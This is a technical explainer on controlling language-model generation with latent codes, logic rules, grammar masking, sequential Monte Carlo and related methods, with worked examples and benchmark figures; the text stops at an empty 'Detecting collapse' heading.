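# Combining learned latent codes with logic rules and probabilistic models to control language generation

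## Language models, latent codes and constraints

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates new texts by sampling from that distribution. Controlled generation means getting the model to produce text that meets a stated condition, such as a product description that covers every listed feature or a line of verse with exactly twelve syllables. One approach uses a latent code, a set of hidden variables that is learned from data and that the generated text depends on. The code may be a vector of numbers, a sequence of labels or a set of concept scores. Because the code is far smaller than the neural network that generates the text, developers may be able to apply rules, grammars and prior knowledge to it without changing the network's billions of weights.

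*Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation* (Li and Rush, 2020) describes a generator trained to turn short tables into sentences. For example, a table that lists a restaurant's name as Clowns, its type as coffee shop, and its location as near Clare Hall could become "Clowns is a coffee shop near Clare Hall".

### Why conditions are hard for a next-token model

Most current language models are autoregressive. They write from left to right, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For a text x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes

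p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Any distribution over texts factorises this way. This form is useful because a neural network can compute each factor quickly, which makes it fast to draw a text by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it.

Now suppose that the sentence about Clowns must end with the words "near Clare Hall". Call this condition α. The ideal output is a draw from p(x | α), which is the model's own distribution restricted to texts that meet α and rescaled to sum to one. Sampling from it token by token requires a new weight for each candidate:

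p(next token | text so far, α) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(α | text so far, next token).

The language model supplies the first factor. The second factor is the probability that the finished text will meet α, which is the total probability of all continuations that meet it. For example, after "Clowns is", the weight of the token "a" depends on every sentence that begins "Clowns is a" and ends "near Clare Hall". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and twenty tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations.

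No efficient general method is known for computing the probability that a language model's text meets a given condition, and finding one would be very surprising. Pachet and Roy (2026) showed in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that this is #P-hard even when the condition is "the text has exactly length L", meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic formula. They take a formula with m true-or-false variables and build an artificial language model around it. The model first writes m random bits as a guess at a solution. It stops there if the guess satisfies the formula, and otherwise writes one more symbol. The probability that the text has length m is then the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so computing this probability would also give the number of solutions.

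This is a worst-case result about a class of models, so some cases can still be easy. A fixed opening is trivial to enforce, since the model can continue from it. Simple models also avoid the difficulty. In a Markov model, a bounded state summarises everything about the past that matters for the future, so an algorithm can add up the probabilities of possible continuations state by state instead of text by text. In a modern network, the next token may depend on the whole preceding text, which Pachet and Roy identify as the source of the difficulty.

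Developers have several ways around the missing factor. Rejection sampling draws complete texts and discards those that break the rule. It preserves the model's distribution exactly, but if one draw in a million meets the rule, each success takes a million draws on average. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses this method as the baseline to speed up. Masking takes much less computation. At each step, the software removes the tokens that would make the rule impossible to meet and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, which amounts to setting the second factor to 1 wherever it is above zero. A completed output then obeys the rule, but it may not make sense. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". The masking tool Guidance returned a string that ended "an heavily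 secured.in the park", while their own method, which estimates the second factor, returned "A man and a woman are walking in the park". This is one hand-picked pair, but it illustrates well that masking does not make the model more likely to choose words that lead up to the required phrase before the rule forces that phrase.

The remaining option is to state the constraint in the prompt. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) asked four open models, with 32 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, for a short, correctly nested string of square and angle brackets. The models consistently failed. They did worse with the rarer kinds of bracket than with the round and square pair common in textbooks, although the nesting rule is the same.

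### Latent variables and the variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoregressive model has no single place where a whole-sentence decision, such as "mention the location first", is written down. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, made this point about the recurrent networks of the time and added a latent code to carry properties of the whole sentence, such as style and topic. A latent-variable model draws a code z first and then a text given that code:

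p(x) = Σ p(z) · p(x | z), summed over all codes z.

For a continuous code, an integral replaces the sum. The prior p(z) is the model's distribution over codes before any text is observed. The codes are called "latent" because the training data contain the texts but not the codes.

Training therefore requires inferring the code from the text. The distribution over codes given an observed text is the posterior, p(z | x) = p(z) · p(x | z) / p(x). In an invented example, z is either "name first", with prior probability 0.8, or "place first", with prior probability 0.2. The sentence "Near Clare Hall is a coffee shop called Clowns" has probability 0.0001 under "name first" and 0.01 under "place first". Then p(x) is 0.00008 + 0.002 = 0.00208, and the posterior probability of "place first" is about 96%.

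Computing p(x) requires a sum over all possible codes, which is simple when there are only two. With one label per word and four possible labels, an eight-word sentence has 65,536 codes and a hundred-word text has about 10⁶⁰. When a neural network links code and text, there is usually no shortcut for the sum, so p(x) is infeasible to compute. The posterior is then infeasible too, because p(x) is its denominator.

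The variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the exact posterior with a learned guess. As Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe it, the model couples two networks. The decoder is the generator p(x | z). The encoder reads a text and outputs an approximate posterior, q(z | x). To train both, one starts from the identity p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x), multiplies and divides by q(z | x), takes logarithms and averages over codes drawn from q. The result is

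log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So the first term can never exceed log p(x), which is why it has the name evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Written out, in the form that *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) also uses, it has two parts:

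ELBO = average of log p(x | z) over codes z drawn from q(z | x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first part favors reconstruction, so the codes the encoder produces for a text should make that text likely under the decoder. The second part penalizes the encoder when its distribution over codes differs from the prior. Without this penalty, the encoder could place its codes anywhere, and a code drawn from the prior might decode to nonsense.

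In the invented example, log p(x) is −6.175 (natural logarithm). An encoder that gives each code probability one half gets a bound of −7.131. The gap of 0.956 is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Raising the bound can therefore improve the generator, the encoder or both, which Kingma and Welling consider the method's main convenience. The method can also fail through posterior collapse, in which the decoder learns to ignore the code. This can happen because the second part of the bound falls to zero if the encoder returns the prior for every text, and a strong autoregressive decoder may model the text well enough without the code.

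### Rules on words and rules on codes

A constraint is hard if every output must meet it and soft if violations only incur a penalty. A hard constraint on text is a set of allowed texts, which a developer may specify as a pattern, a grammar or a logical formula. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) uses one formula for both kinds of constraint. The formula multiplies the probability of each candidate answer by exp(−Cλ(1 − r)), where r is the degree from 0 to 1 to which the answer satisfies the rule, λ is the confidence in the rule and C is an overall strength. With the paper's usual settings of C = 6 and λ = 1, an answer that breaks a rule completely keeps about 0.25% of its original weight. As λ goes to infinity, this percentage falls to zero and the rule becomes hard.

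Some constraints apply only to an average, so they are less strict than they look. For example, a model can satisfy "the expected number of verbs in a sentence is at least one" by putting half its probability on analyses with two verbs and half on analyses with none.

A rule can refer to the words or to the code. In the scheme of Li and Rush, the code for the Clowns sentence is a sequence of labels, each saying which table field a stretch of text describes:

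| Text | Clowns | is a | coffee shop | near | Clare Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | name | other | type | other | near |

A rule on words might require the string "Clare Hall" to appear. Software can check this with certainty, but "Clare Hall is a coffee shop near Clowns" passes, and a correct paraphrase such as "by the Hall" fails. The corresponding rule on the latent code requires some stretch of text to carry the label "near". The same rule works for other restaurants, and it extends easily to decisions that are awkward to state in words, such as putting the location before the name. However, it constrains only the labels, so whether the text under a label describes that field depends on what the model learned.

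### Origins

Researchers were using prior knowledge to control hidden variables before neural text generation. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) addressed tasks such as tagging words with their parts of speech when few or no labelled examples exist. Its running example is the constraint that every sentence has at least one verb. Building this into a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which each word depends on a hidden state and each state only on the one before, would complicate the model, because every state would have to track whether a verb had occurred. Ganchev and colleagues instead kept the model unchanged and subtracted from the training objective a penalty for the distance between the model's posterior and the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraint on average. Hu and colleagues applied the same principle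 to neural classifiers in 2016. At each training step they used the rules to reweight the network's predictions, forming a "teacher", and trained the network to imitate the teacher as well as the true labels. One rule, that in a sentence of the form "A but B" the sentiment of B prevails, raised accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences from 87.2% to 88.8% for the trained network and 89.3% for the teacher. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) turned to generation, adding separate codes for sentiment and tense to a text VAE. Its closing discussion suggested that the readable code could serve as an interface between a neural generator and logic rules or structured probabilistic models, but the paper did not test this.

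### Two kinds of interface

"Interface" can mean that people can name the code's values and set them on purpose, which makes the code human-readable. It can also mean that an algorithm can compute with the code exactly. Scribner and colleagues call a model tractable if it can compute the probability of meeting a constraint exactly and in polynomial time, so that computing time doesn't grow exponentially with text length. The two properties are easy to confuse, but a code may have one without the other.

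The 2017 system by Hu and colleagues has a readable sentiment code. Setting it to "positive" usually produces a positive sentence. But the decoder is a recurrent network, and there is no efficient way to compute how often a given setting will produce the requested sentiment. Hu and colleagues had to estimate this by generating 30,000 sentences and running a separate classifier on them. The classifier agreed with the requested sentiment 85.1% of the time when the system was trained on 2,837 labelled sentences, and 70.7% of the time when it was trained on 250. These figures are rough because the classifier was itself about 90% accurate on real reviews, and they cover only sentences of at most fifteen words.

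Zhang and colleagues use an HMM with 32,768 hidden states, which lets an algorithm sum exactly over all possible continuations. Nobody has labeled the states, and the method does not need labels. The latent vector in a standard text VAE generally offers neither interpretable labels nor exact sums, since its dimensions mix several features of the sentence.

A part-of-speech HMM has both interpretable states ("noun", "verb" and so on) and routine exact computation. But it is a crude model of language, as Ganchev and colleagues admit of the generative models of their day. Much of the later work tries to keep both properties while modeling language better. Li and Rush partly succeed. Their labels correspond to table fields, and exact computation is possible under the encoder's approximate posterior, though not under the generator itself.

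### Where a rule can attach

During training, a rule can act on the posterior. If a training sentence contains "Clare Hall" and the table lists that value under "near", a penalty grows whenever the encoder gives those words another label. Nothing enforces the rule after training, so the model has only a learned tendency to follow it, and Ganchev and colleagues warn that constraints met in training may fail on new data. The method also needs a suitable latent code. In *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, Hu, Yang and colleagues objected that many deep generative models have no meaningful latent variables to constrain, and that the standard method requires designers to fix every constraint in advance.

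A person or a program can apply the rule at generation time by choosing the code. To put the location first, for example, they fix a label sequence that starts with "near", and the decoder fills in the words. The decoder may not produce the intended sentence. Li and Rush printed eight sentences about Clowns, each generated from a label sequence fixed beforehand, but one begins "Clare Hall is a 5 star coffee shop near to Clowns".

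The third place is a tractable model that runs beside the generator. Here the language model needs no code of its own. A simpler companion, trained on its output, supplies the factor that was missing from the calculation of p(x | α):

p(next token | text so far, α) ∝ p_LM(next token | text so far) · p_companion(α | text so far, next token).

For the Clowns sentence, the companion would estimate, for each candidate word, how likely "Clare Hall" still is to appear if that word comes next. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that the finished text meets such a rule, because a token that rules out every valid ending gets weight zero. The companion only approximates the language model, so the sentences follow p(x | α) approximately. The guarantee covers only the presence of the words listed in the rule, not what the sentence says about them.

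## Deciding whether a learned code is needed

To use a latent code, developers must train an encoder or retrain the generator, make sure the decoder uses the code, and check that each setting still produces the intended text. Many constraints don't need a latent code, because one of several other methods can apply them directly to the words an existing language model generates.

### Stating the constraint in the prompt

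Writing the constraint into the prompt requires no training and no access to the model's probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will meet the constraint, and it works less well as constraints are added. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and checked every answer with a program. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting all the constraints on 64.2% of prompts. Its success rate fell below half at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Much of this decline comes from multiplying probabilities, since failures on different constraints were nearly independent. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet eight independent ones only 43% of the time.

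Some kinds of constraint are much easier to satisfy than others. Over all prompt sizes, Vasileva's models included required words about 80% of the time and avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time, compared with an average success rate of 43% across all 36 types of constraint. When she added more to the prompt, compliance with structural constraints, such as sentence and paragraph counts, fell twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary constraints.

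Models also struggle to follow format constraints across a conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns and tested 14 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The tasks were possible, since each had been solved by a strong model at least once in eight attempts. But the constraints were deliberately difficult, and frontier models score close to 100% on IFEval, an older test with simpler ones.

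Attaching each constraint to a particular part of the text helps. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, draft documents under constraints. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 0.96 out of 1, when each constraint applied to one section of a given outline. When the constraints applied to the whole response, it averaged 0.71 and no model scored above 0.85, even though these prompts had far fewer constraints. A language model judged whether responses met the constraints on content, and its verdicts matched human ones only moderately well, so small differences between models mean little. None of these tests includes the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may do better.

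Models still often miss an exact length, even for very short answers. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models complied 49.5% of the time. In a companion experiment with the instruction "Use no word count except N", the rate was 18.7%. A range is much easier to hit, and six mostly smaller or older models stayed between 8 and 12 words in 89.4% of cases. For longer texts, *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports that the error grows with length in three small open models.

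When a program can check the constraint, failed outputs can be discarded and the model run again. This helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because a model that fails on a prompt once tends to fail on it again. If half of all attempts succeed, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. In Vasileva's test of three models, five tries raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent tries would have raised it by 51 to 54. Retrying doesn't help when every attempt fails, and Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found that no model gave a single perfect response once the prompt held 80 instructions.

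A response can pass the check and still be poor. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models obeyed most simple bans, such as "no commas", more than 90% of the time, but their compliant answers were much less helpful than their unconstrained ones. The satisfaction rate alone would not reveal this drop.

### Masking tokens with a grammar

Unlike prompting, masking guarantees that the text follows the rule. It blocks tokens that would make the rule impossible to meet and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The developer writes the rule as a regular expression (a pattern for strings) or a grammar, and the software tracks the text's position in the pattern. Outlines, a widely used library, compiles a regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the text token by token. Guidance looks up valid continuations in a prefix tree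 during generation, and XGrammar handles grammars with nested structure.

The method suits formats that software has to read. Zhan and colleagues asked six models for JSON, a common data format, with exactly the requested fields and nothing else. Only 13.1% of responses qualified, and almost all the others failed because a program could not parse them. A mask that enforces the JSON grammar prevents these failures if the model has enough tokens to finish. Valid syntax can also help with the task itself. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026), models solved more program-writing problems with a grammar mask than without one, partly because every answer was well formed and partly because shorter answers left time for more attempts.

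The drawback is the distortion of the model's distribution. Let Aᵢ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step i. Rescaling divides by Aᵢ at each step, so a valid text x has probability

p_mask(x) = p(x) / (A₁ · A₂ · … · Aₙ).

The correct conditional distribution divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, p(α). With masking, the divisor varies from text to text, which favors texts that passed through steps where the model assigned low probability to all the allowed tokens.

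Suppose a ten-word description must contain the word "cheap", and a model gives "cheap" a probability of 1% at every position, whatever came before. The mask removes nothing during the first nine steps, because "cheap" could still come later. The chance that "cheap" appears in those nine steps is 8.6%. In the other 91.4% of cases, the mask blocks everything except "cheap" at the tenth step, whatever the first nine words are.

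The unconstrained model includes "cheap" somewhere with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.56%, and includes it for the first time in the last position with probability 0.99⁹ · 0.01, or 0.91%. So in the correct distribution, "cheap" first appears in the last position in only 9.6% of the texts that meet the rule. Masking raises this to 91.4%. In a real sentence, "cheap" may also make no sense in the last position.

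Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) call this behavior myopic in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*. The size of the problem is easy to monitor by recording Aᵢ at every step. If the values stay near 1, the model was already producing valid text and the mask has changed little. The prompt should therefore also describe the format. *The Format Tax* (2026) excluded experiments that combined a grammar mask with a prompt that didn't mention the format, because the output was incoherent.

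### Searching for a sentence that meets the rule

Before current chat models, researchers often treated keyword constraints as a search problem. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) accepts any logical formula about which phrases must or must not occur. For example, (food ∨ foods) ∧ ¬pork requires "food" or "foods" and forbids "pork". The algorithm extends beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial sentences and adds one token to each at every step.

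At each step, NeuroLogic discards candidates that have permanently broken a rule, for instance by using "pork", and those that rank too low in probability or in the number of conditions met. It then groups the remaining candidates by which conditions they have permanently satisfied and takes the best from each group in turn. Without the groups, candidates that quickly include the easy keywords would displace those that have fitted in a difficult one.

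CommonGen tests whether a model can write a sentence using a set of everyday concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw. The method raised the share of these concepts covered from 82.2% to 97.7% for a fine-tuned GPT-2, and from 8.3% to 96.0% for a GPT-2 without task training. It can't guarantee that the output meets the rule, because the search keeps only a few candidates and may discard every one that could have met it. It also returns the best sentence it finds rather than a sample from p(x | α). The method can be slow, too. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) estimated that running it on about 100,000 prompts would take 165 hours on one 48-gigabyte processor. On a random subset of those prompts, at least 30% of the outputs were empty.

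### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo also keeps many partial texts, called particles, but it uses them to approximate the correct distribution. Each round has three steps:

1. Propose: extend every particle by one token, for example with the masked model.
2. Weight: multiply each particle's weight by a correction for the difference between the proposal and the target. For a masked proposal, the correction is Aᵢ.
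3. Resample: draw a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, and then make all weights equal again.

Software often resamples only when the weights have become very uneven.

With 1,000 particles in the "cheap" example, about 86 contain "cheap" within the first nine words and keep a weight of 1. In the other 914, the mask forced the word at the end, where A₁₀ was 0.01, so their weights add up to about 9. Resampling by these weights corrects the mask's distortion, and the forced endings then make up about 9.6% of the set, which is the correct share.

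This depends on having enough particles. With only ten, there is a 40% chance that none of them contains "cheap" before the last word. In that case, all ten end with the forced word and have equal weights, so resampling does not help.

Scoring unfinished texts makes the method more efficient. After five words, a text without "cheap" has a 4.9% chance of including it in the remaining five, while a text that already has it is certain to succeed. If the particles carry these chances as weights, resampling copies the texts that already have the word about twenty times as often. Later weights divide this factor out, which keeps the final distribution correct. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) describes getting such a score either by training a function to predict success or by running the checker on the unfinished text, as Lew and colleagues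 (2023) and Loula and colleagues (2025) did.

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues also list drawbacks. The number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Resampling can leave many copies of a few ancestors, which reduces the variety of the outputs, and the results depend heavily on the choice of proposal. A developer who can run only a few particles should expect little improvement for rare constraints.

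### Approximating the model around one sample

The 2023 paper on the pseudo-semantic loss avoids the infeasible sum over continuations by replacing the language model with a simpler distribution that is accurate only near one sampled text. Let s be a text drawn from the model, and let s₋ᵢ be that text without its i-th word. The local distribution is

p̃ₛ(x) = p(x₁ | s₋₁) · p(x₂ | s₋₂) · … · p(xₙ | s₋ₙ).

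Each factor is the model's probability for a word at position i, given the words of s at all other positions. The positions no longer depend on each other, so the probability that a rule is satisfied becomes easy to compute for many rules.

Suppose the model has written "Clowns is a nice coffee shop", and the text must contain "cheap". With the rest of the sentence fixed, let "cheap" have probability 0.1 in place of "nice" and 0.001 in each of the other five positions. The local probability of meeting the rule is 1 − 0.9 · 0.999⁵, or about 10.4%. Given that the rule holds, "cheap" has a 96% chance of appearing where "nice" was. The approximation puts the required word where it fits, which masking could not do.

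For more complicated rules, a compiler turns the logical formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates. The software enters the local word probabilities at the bottom, multiplies them at AND gates and adds them at OR gates. The value at the top is the probability that the rule holds. This works because the compiler ensures that the inputs of an AND gate involve different variables and the inputs of an OR gate can't both be true. For some formulas, such a circuit is exponentially large.

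The basic recipe requires the model to score every text that differs from s in one position. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about a million texts. The resulting local distribution also covers only a small neighborhood around s. For GPT-2, its entropy (a measure of spread) averaged 35 bits, against 81 for the full model. Near s, it diverged from GPT-2 by an average of 4.8 bits, which the 2023 paper treats as a close match.

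#### Using the approximation as a training loss

The pseudo-semantic loss is the negative log of the average of p̃ₛ(α) over samples s. Adding it to the training objective penalizes the network when texts close to its own samples break the rule.

| Task | Measure | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, ten empty cells | Puzzles solved | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| Route on a game map | Valid routes | 76.6% | 79.0% |
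| Route on a game map | Cheapest routes | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-2, banned word list | Prompts with at least one toxic output in 25 | 14.1% | 9.8% |

The first three rows used small recurrent networks. In the last row, both models were also fine-tuned on GPT-2's own non-toxic output, and the original GPT-2 scored 34.1%. A separate classifier measured toxicity, so the training reduced toxic writing in general, not just the listed words. The approach makes sense for a rule that applies to every future output, because it adds no work at generation time. However, it doesn't guarantee that outputs will follow the rule, as the Sudoku result shows.

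#### Repairing a sample

Locally constrained resampling, the 2024 method, uses the same approximation at generation time and does guarantee the rule. It draws an ordinary sample s and builds the local distribution around it. Then it draws a repaired text x from p̃ₛ(x | α), which can only produce valid texts. Since the repaired texts do not follow the language model's distribution exactly, the method draws several and gives each the weight

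w = p(x) · p̃ₓ(s) / (p(s) · p̃ₛ(x | α)).

The denominator is the probability of arriving at x by way of s. The numerator is large if the language model assigns a high probability to x and s is a plausible neighbor of x. The method then picks one repaired text in proportion to the weights. As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches a draw from p(x | α). Unlike sequential Monte Carlo, the method resamples only once, on complete texts.

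With this method, Llama 3 8B solved every one of 1,000 test Sudokus with ten empty cells, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% from a prompt alone. The constraint contains the rules of Sudoku and each puzzle has one solution, so any valid output is the right answer, which makes the comparison less impressive. The toxicity test better shows the value of considering the whole text. Llama 3 8B produced toxic output for 38.3% of toxic prompts. Masking a list of offensive words reduced this to 32.4%, and locally constrained resampling with the same list reduced it to 28.0%. Both left the text about as predictable to a larger model as before. The advantage over masking is modest, and a developer has to weigh it against the additional computation.

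#### Steering with a classifier

None of these circuits can express "the text is polite", because politeness can't be defined by a list of words. Developers usually have a classifier for it, a neural network that reads a whole text and returns a score φ. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N, which generates N texts and keeps the one with the highest score. This fails when almost no sample has the desired property.

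Semantic Probabilistic Control estimates the classifier's score while the text is still unfinished. For each likely next token, a fast auxiliary model fills in a possible continuation s. The method then builds the local distribution around s and computes the average embedding of texts under it, where an embedding is the vector of numbers that represents words inside the classifier. A linear approximation gives the expected score:

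average φ ≈ φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (average embedding − embedding of s).

The gradient ∇φ(s) describes how the score changes as the embedding moves, so one run of the classifier is enough to estimate the score for all texts near s. Tokens with a higher estimate get more weight.

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.2 1B with 400 prompts, half of them toxic. Ordinary sampling produced toxic text 37.25% of the time, best-of-N 2.75% and the new method 0.25%. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, was 12.2 for ordinary sampling, 15.5 for best-of-N and 14.9 for the new method. When the aim was instead to produce toxic text, which the model rarely does after a harmless prompt, best-of-N succeeded 62.5% of the time and the new method 93.75%, but perplexity rose to 23.9.

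The same classifier both steered the text and scored it. Some of the gain may therefore come from exploiting the classifier's mistakes, and measuring how much would require an independent evaluator. Best-of-N achieved most of the reduction in toxicity with far simpler software.

### Matching the method to the constraint

All the methods with a guarantee need a rule that software can check against the words. A learned code becomes attractive when the text can express the constrained content in too many ways for such a rule to cover. "Mention the location before the name" is easy to check if both appear exactly as in the table. If the location may appear as "by the Hall", the system has to recognize which words describe it. Li and Rush's control states, labels that tie stretches of text to table fields, are meant to do this. Even then, a prompt with an outline is worth trying first, since frontier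 models followed the required section structure almost perfectly in the tests by Goldstein and colleagues.

The need for a learned code is least clear for patterns of inference, such as a conclusion that must follow from two premises by substituting one term for another. None of the experiments above tested such a constraint. A user can request the pattern in a prompt, but a mask can enforce it only if someone first translates the statements into a formal language.

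The table gives the simplest method likely to be adequate for each type of constraint. Ctrl-G, Zhang and colleagues' method, runs a hidden Markov model alongside the generator.

| Constraint | Simplest adequate method | When to use something else |
|---|---|---|
| Format, such as valid JSON | Describe the format in the prompt and mask with a grammar | If the allowed tokens often have low total probability, add weighting and resampling |
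| Keywords | Prompt, check by program and retry | If every output must comply and read naturally, use Ctrl-G |
| Length | Ask for a range, check and retry | For an exact count, use Ctrl-G, or a mask if an abrupt ending is acceptable |
| Style | Prompt, then best-of-N with a classifier | If almost no sample qualifies, steer with the classifier during generation; consider a code if people need a reusable setting |
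| Content plan | Prompt with an outline and attach each constraint to a section | If a program must set the plan and wording varies too much for string checks, learn a code with one label per stretch of text |
| Inference pattern | Prompt, with a formal checker where the statements can be translated | If no checker exists and the pattern must be adjustable, a learned code is worth testing |

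## Choosing the kind of code and keeping it in use

The form of a code determines which rules it can support, what an algorithm can compute about it, and how much labeled data it needs. Even after training, the decoder may ignore the code or use it in a way that no person can interpret.

### Four kinds of code

The table compares four common forms, with invented values for the sentence "Clowns is a coffee shop near Clare Hall".

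| Code | Example | Rules it can carry | Inference | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous sentence vector | 0.41, −1.20, 0.07, … | Scores and regions, such as "politeness above 0.9" | Approximate posterior; search by gradient | None for training; labels to find out what the values mean |
| Codebook entries | 7, 212, 40 | Required, banned, counted or ordered entries | Exact sums for one entry per text; for longer codes, only if the model has a simple structure | None for training; labels or inspection to name the entries |
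| Labels over spans | name, other, type, other, near | Presence, order and number of named parts | Exact sums if each label depends only on its neighbors | A list of labels, plus rules or examples that tie them to text |
| Named concept scores | formality 0.3, location detail 0.9 | Thresholds and combinations of concepts | A network reads the scores from the text; search by gradient | Usually labels for every concept, from people or another model |

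A developer can train a continuous vector or a codebook on plain text, but then has to work out what the values mean. With span labels and concept scores, the developer chooses the meanings in advance, which requires labels or prior knowledge. Li and Rush's control states are span labels. Concept scores usually come from concept bottlenecks, which route a model's computation through named scores.

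### How vector quantization works

Vector quantization is the standard way to learn a codebook. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built it into an autoencoder called the VQ-VAE. Suppose that the codebook has four entries with two numbers each: e₁ = (0, 0), e₂ = (1, 0), e₃ = (0, 1) and e₄ = (1, 1). The encoder reads a text and outputs z = (0.8, 0.3). One training step then goes as follows:

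1. Look up the nearest entry. The squared distances from z to the four entries are 0.73, 0.13, 1.13 and 0.53, so the code is 2.
2. Decode. The decoder receives e₂ = (1, 0) instead of the encoder's output and computes the probability of the original text.
3. Update the decoder and the encoder. The lookup has no useful derivative, because a small change in z usually leaves the code at 2. The software therefore computes the gradient at (1, 0) and applies it to z as if the lookup hadn't happened. If the gradient favors a larger second number, z moves up, and once that number passes 0.5 the code changes to 4.
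4. Move the chosen entry toward the encoder's output, for example from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.06).
5. Pull the encoder's output toward the chosen entry, so that it doesn't drift away faster than the entry can follow.

The loss has one term for reconstruction, one for moving the entry and one for holding the encoder in place:

loss = −log p(x | eₖ) + ‖sg[z] − eₖ‖² + β‖z − sg[eₖ]‖².

k is the chosen entry, and sg makes the software treat a quantity as a constant. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the copied gradient in step 3 is biased but effective, and compares the fitting of the entries to k-means clustering.

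An encoder for longer inputs outputs several vectors, and each is matched to an entry separately. Generating new examples also requires a prior over sequences of entries, which van den Oord and colleagues fitted after training the autoencoder. On a standard set of small images, their discrete model, the VQ-VAE, scored 4.67 bits per dimension (lower is better), close to the 4.51 of a continuous VAE and better than the 5.14 of an earlier discrete method.

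### Symbols for rules, vectors for gradients

Codebook entries suit symbolic rules because software can test whether two entries are equal. A small finite automaton can check a rule such as "if entry 7 occurs, entry 12 must come next." To write a similar rule for continuous vectors, someone has to decide which vectors meet each condition, for instance by training a classifier and choosing a threshold.

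Continuous vectors are better suited to search than codes drawn from a codebook. If a classifier scores politeness as a smooth function of the vector, the gradient shows which way to move the vector to raise the score. Codebook entries have no such gradient, and a code of five entries from a list of 10,000 has 10²⁰ possible values, too many to try one by one.

A continuous vector can also hold more text. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compressed four tokens at a time into a vector of ten numbers and recovered over 99.9% of the tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, a codebook would need about 10¹⁸ entries to have one for every four-token string. But a small error in the ten-number vector could make it decode to unrelated text, so the final version used 128 numbers and added noise during training.

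### Why decoders ignore the code

Bowman and colleagues found that almost all straightforward training runs of their sentence VAE ended in posterior collapse, producing what was in effect an ordinary language model.

This is attractive because the lower bound used in training subtracts the divergence KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)), so any information that the encoder puts into the code increases the amount subtracted. The invented sentence from earlier has two possible codes, "name first" and "place first". With the exact posterior, the average log probability of the sentence given its code is −4.782 and the divergence is 1.393, so the bound is −6.175.

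A decoder that ignores the code can give the sentence the same overall probability, 0.00208, whose log is −6.175. The encoder can then return the prior, which makes the KL penalty zero, so the objective is also −6.175. The model that uses its code therefore scores no better, and it scores worse while its encoder is inaccurate, as with the half-and-half encoder and its bound of −7.131.

Training can also get stuck in this state. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016) explain in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* that the decoder gains little from the code at first, so the encoder moves toward the prior. The gradients that reach the encoder are then mostly noise, which makes the state hard to escape.

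Some uncertainty about the code may not come from training. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) studies a linear model whose exact posterior is easy to compute. Even in that model, the observations leave the latent values partly undetermined unless there are many observed variables.

### Detecting collapse

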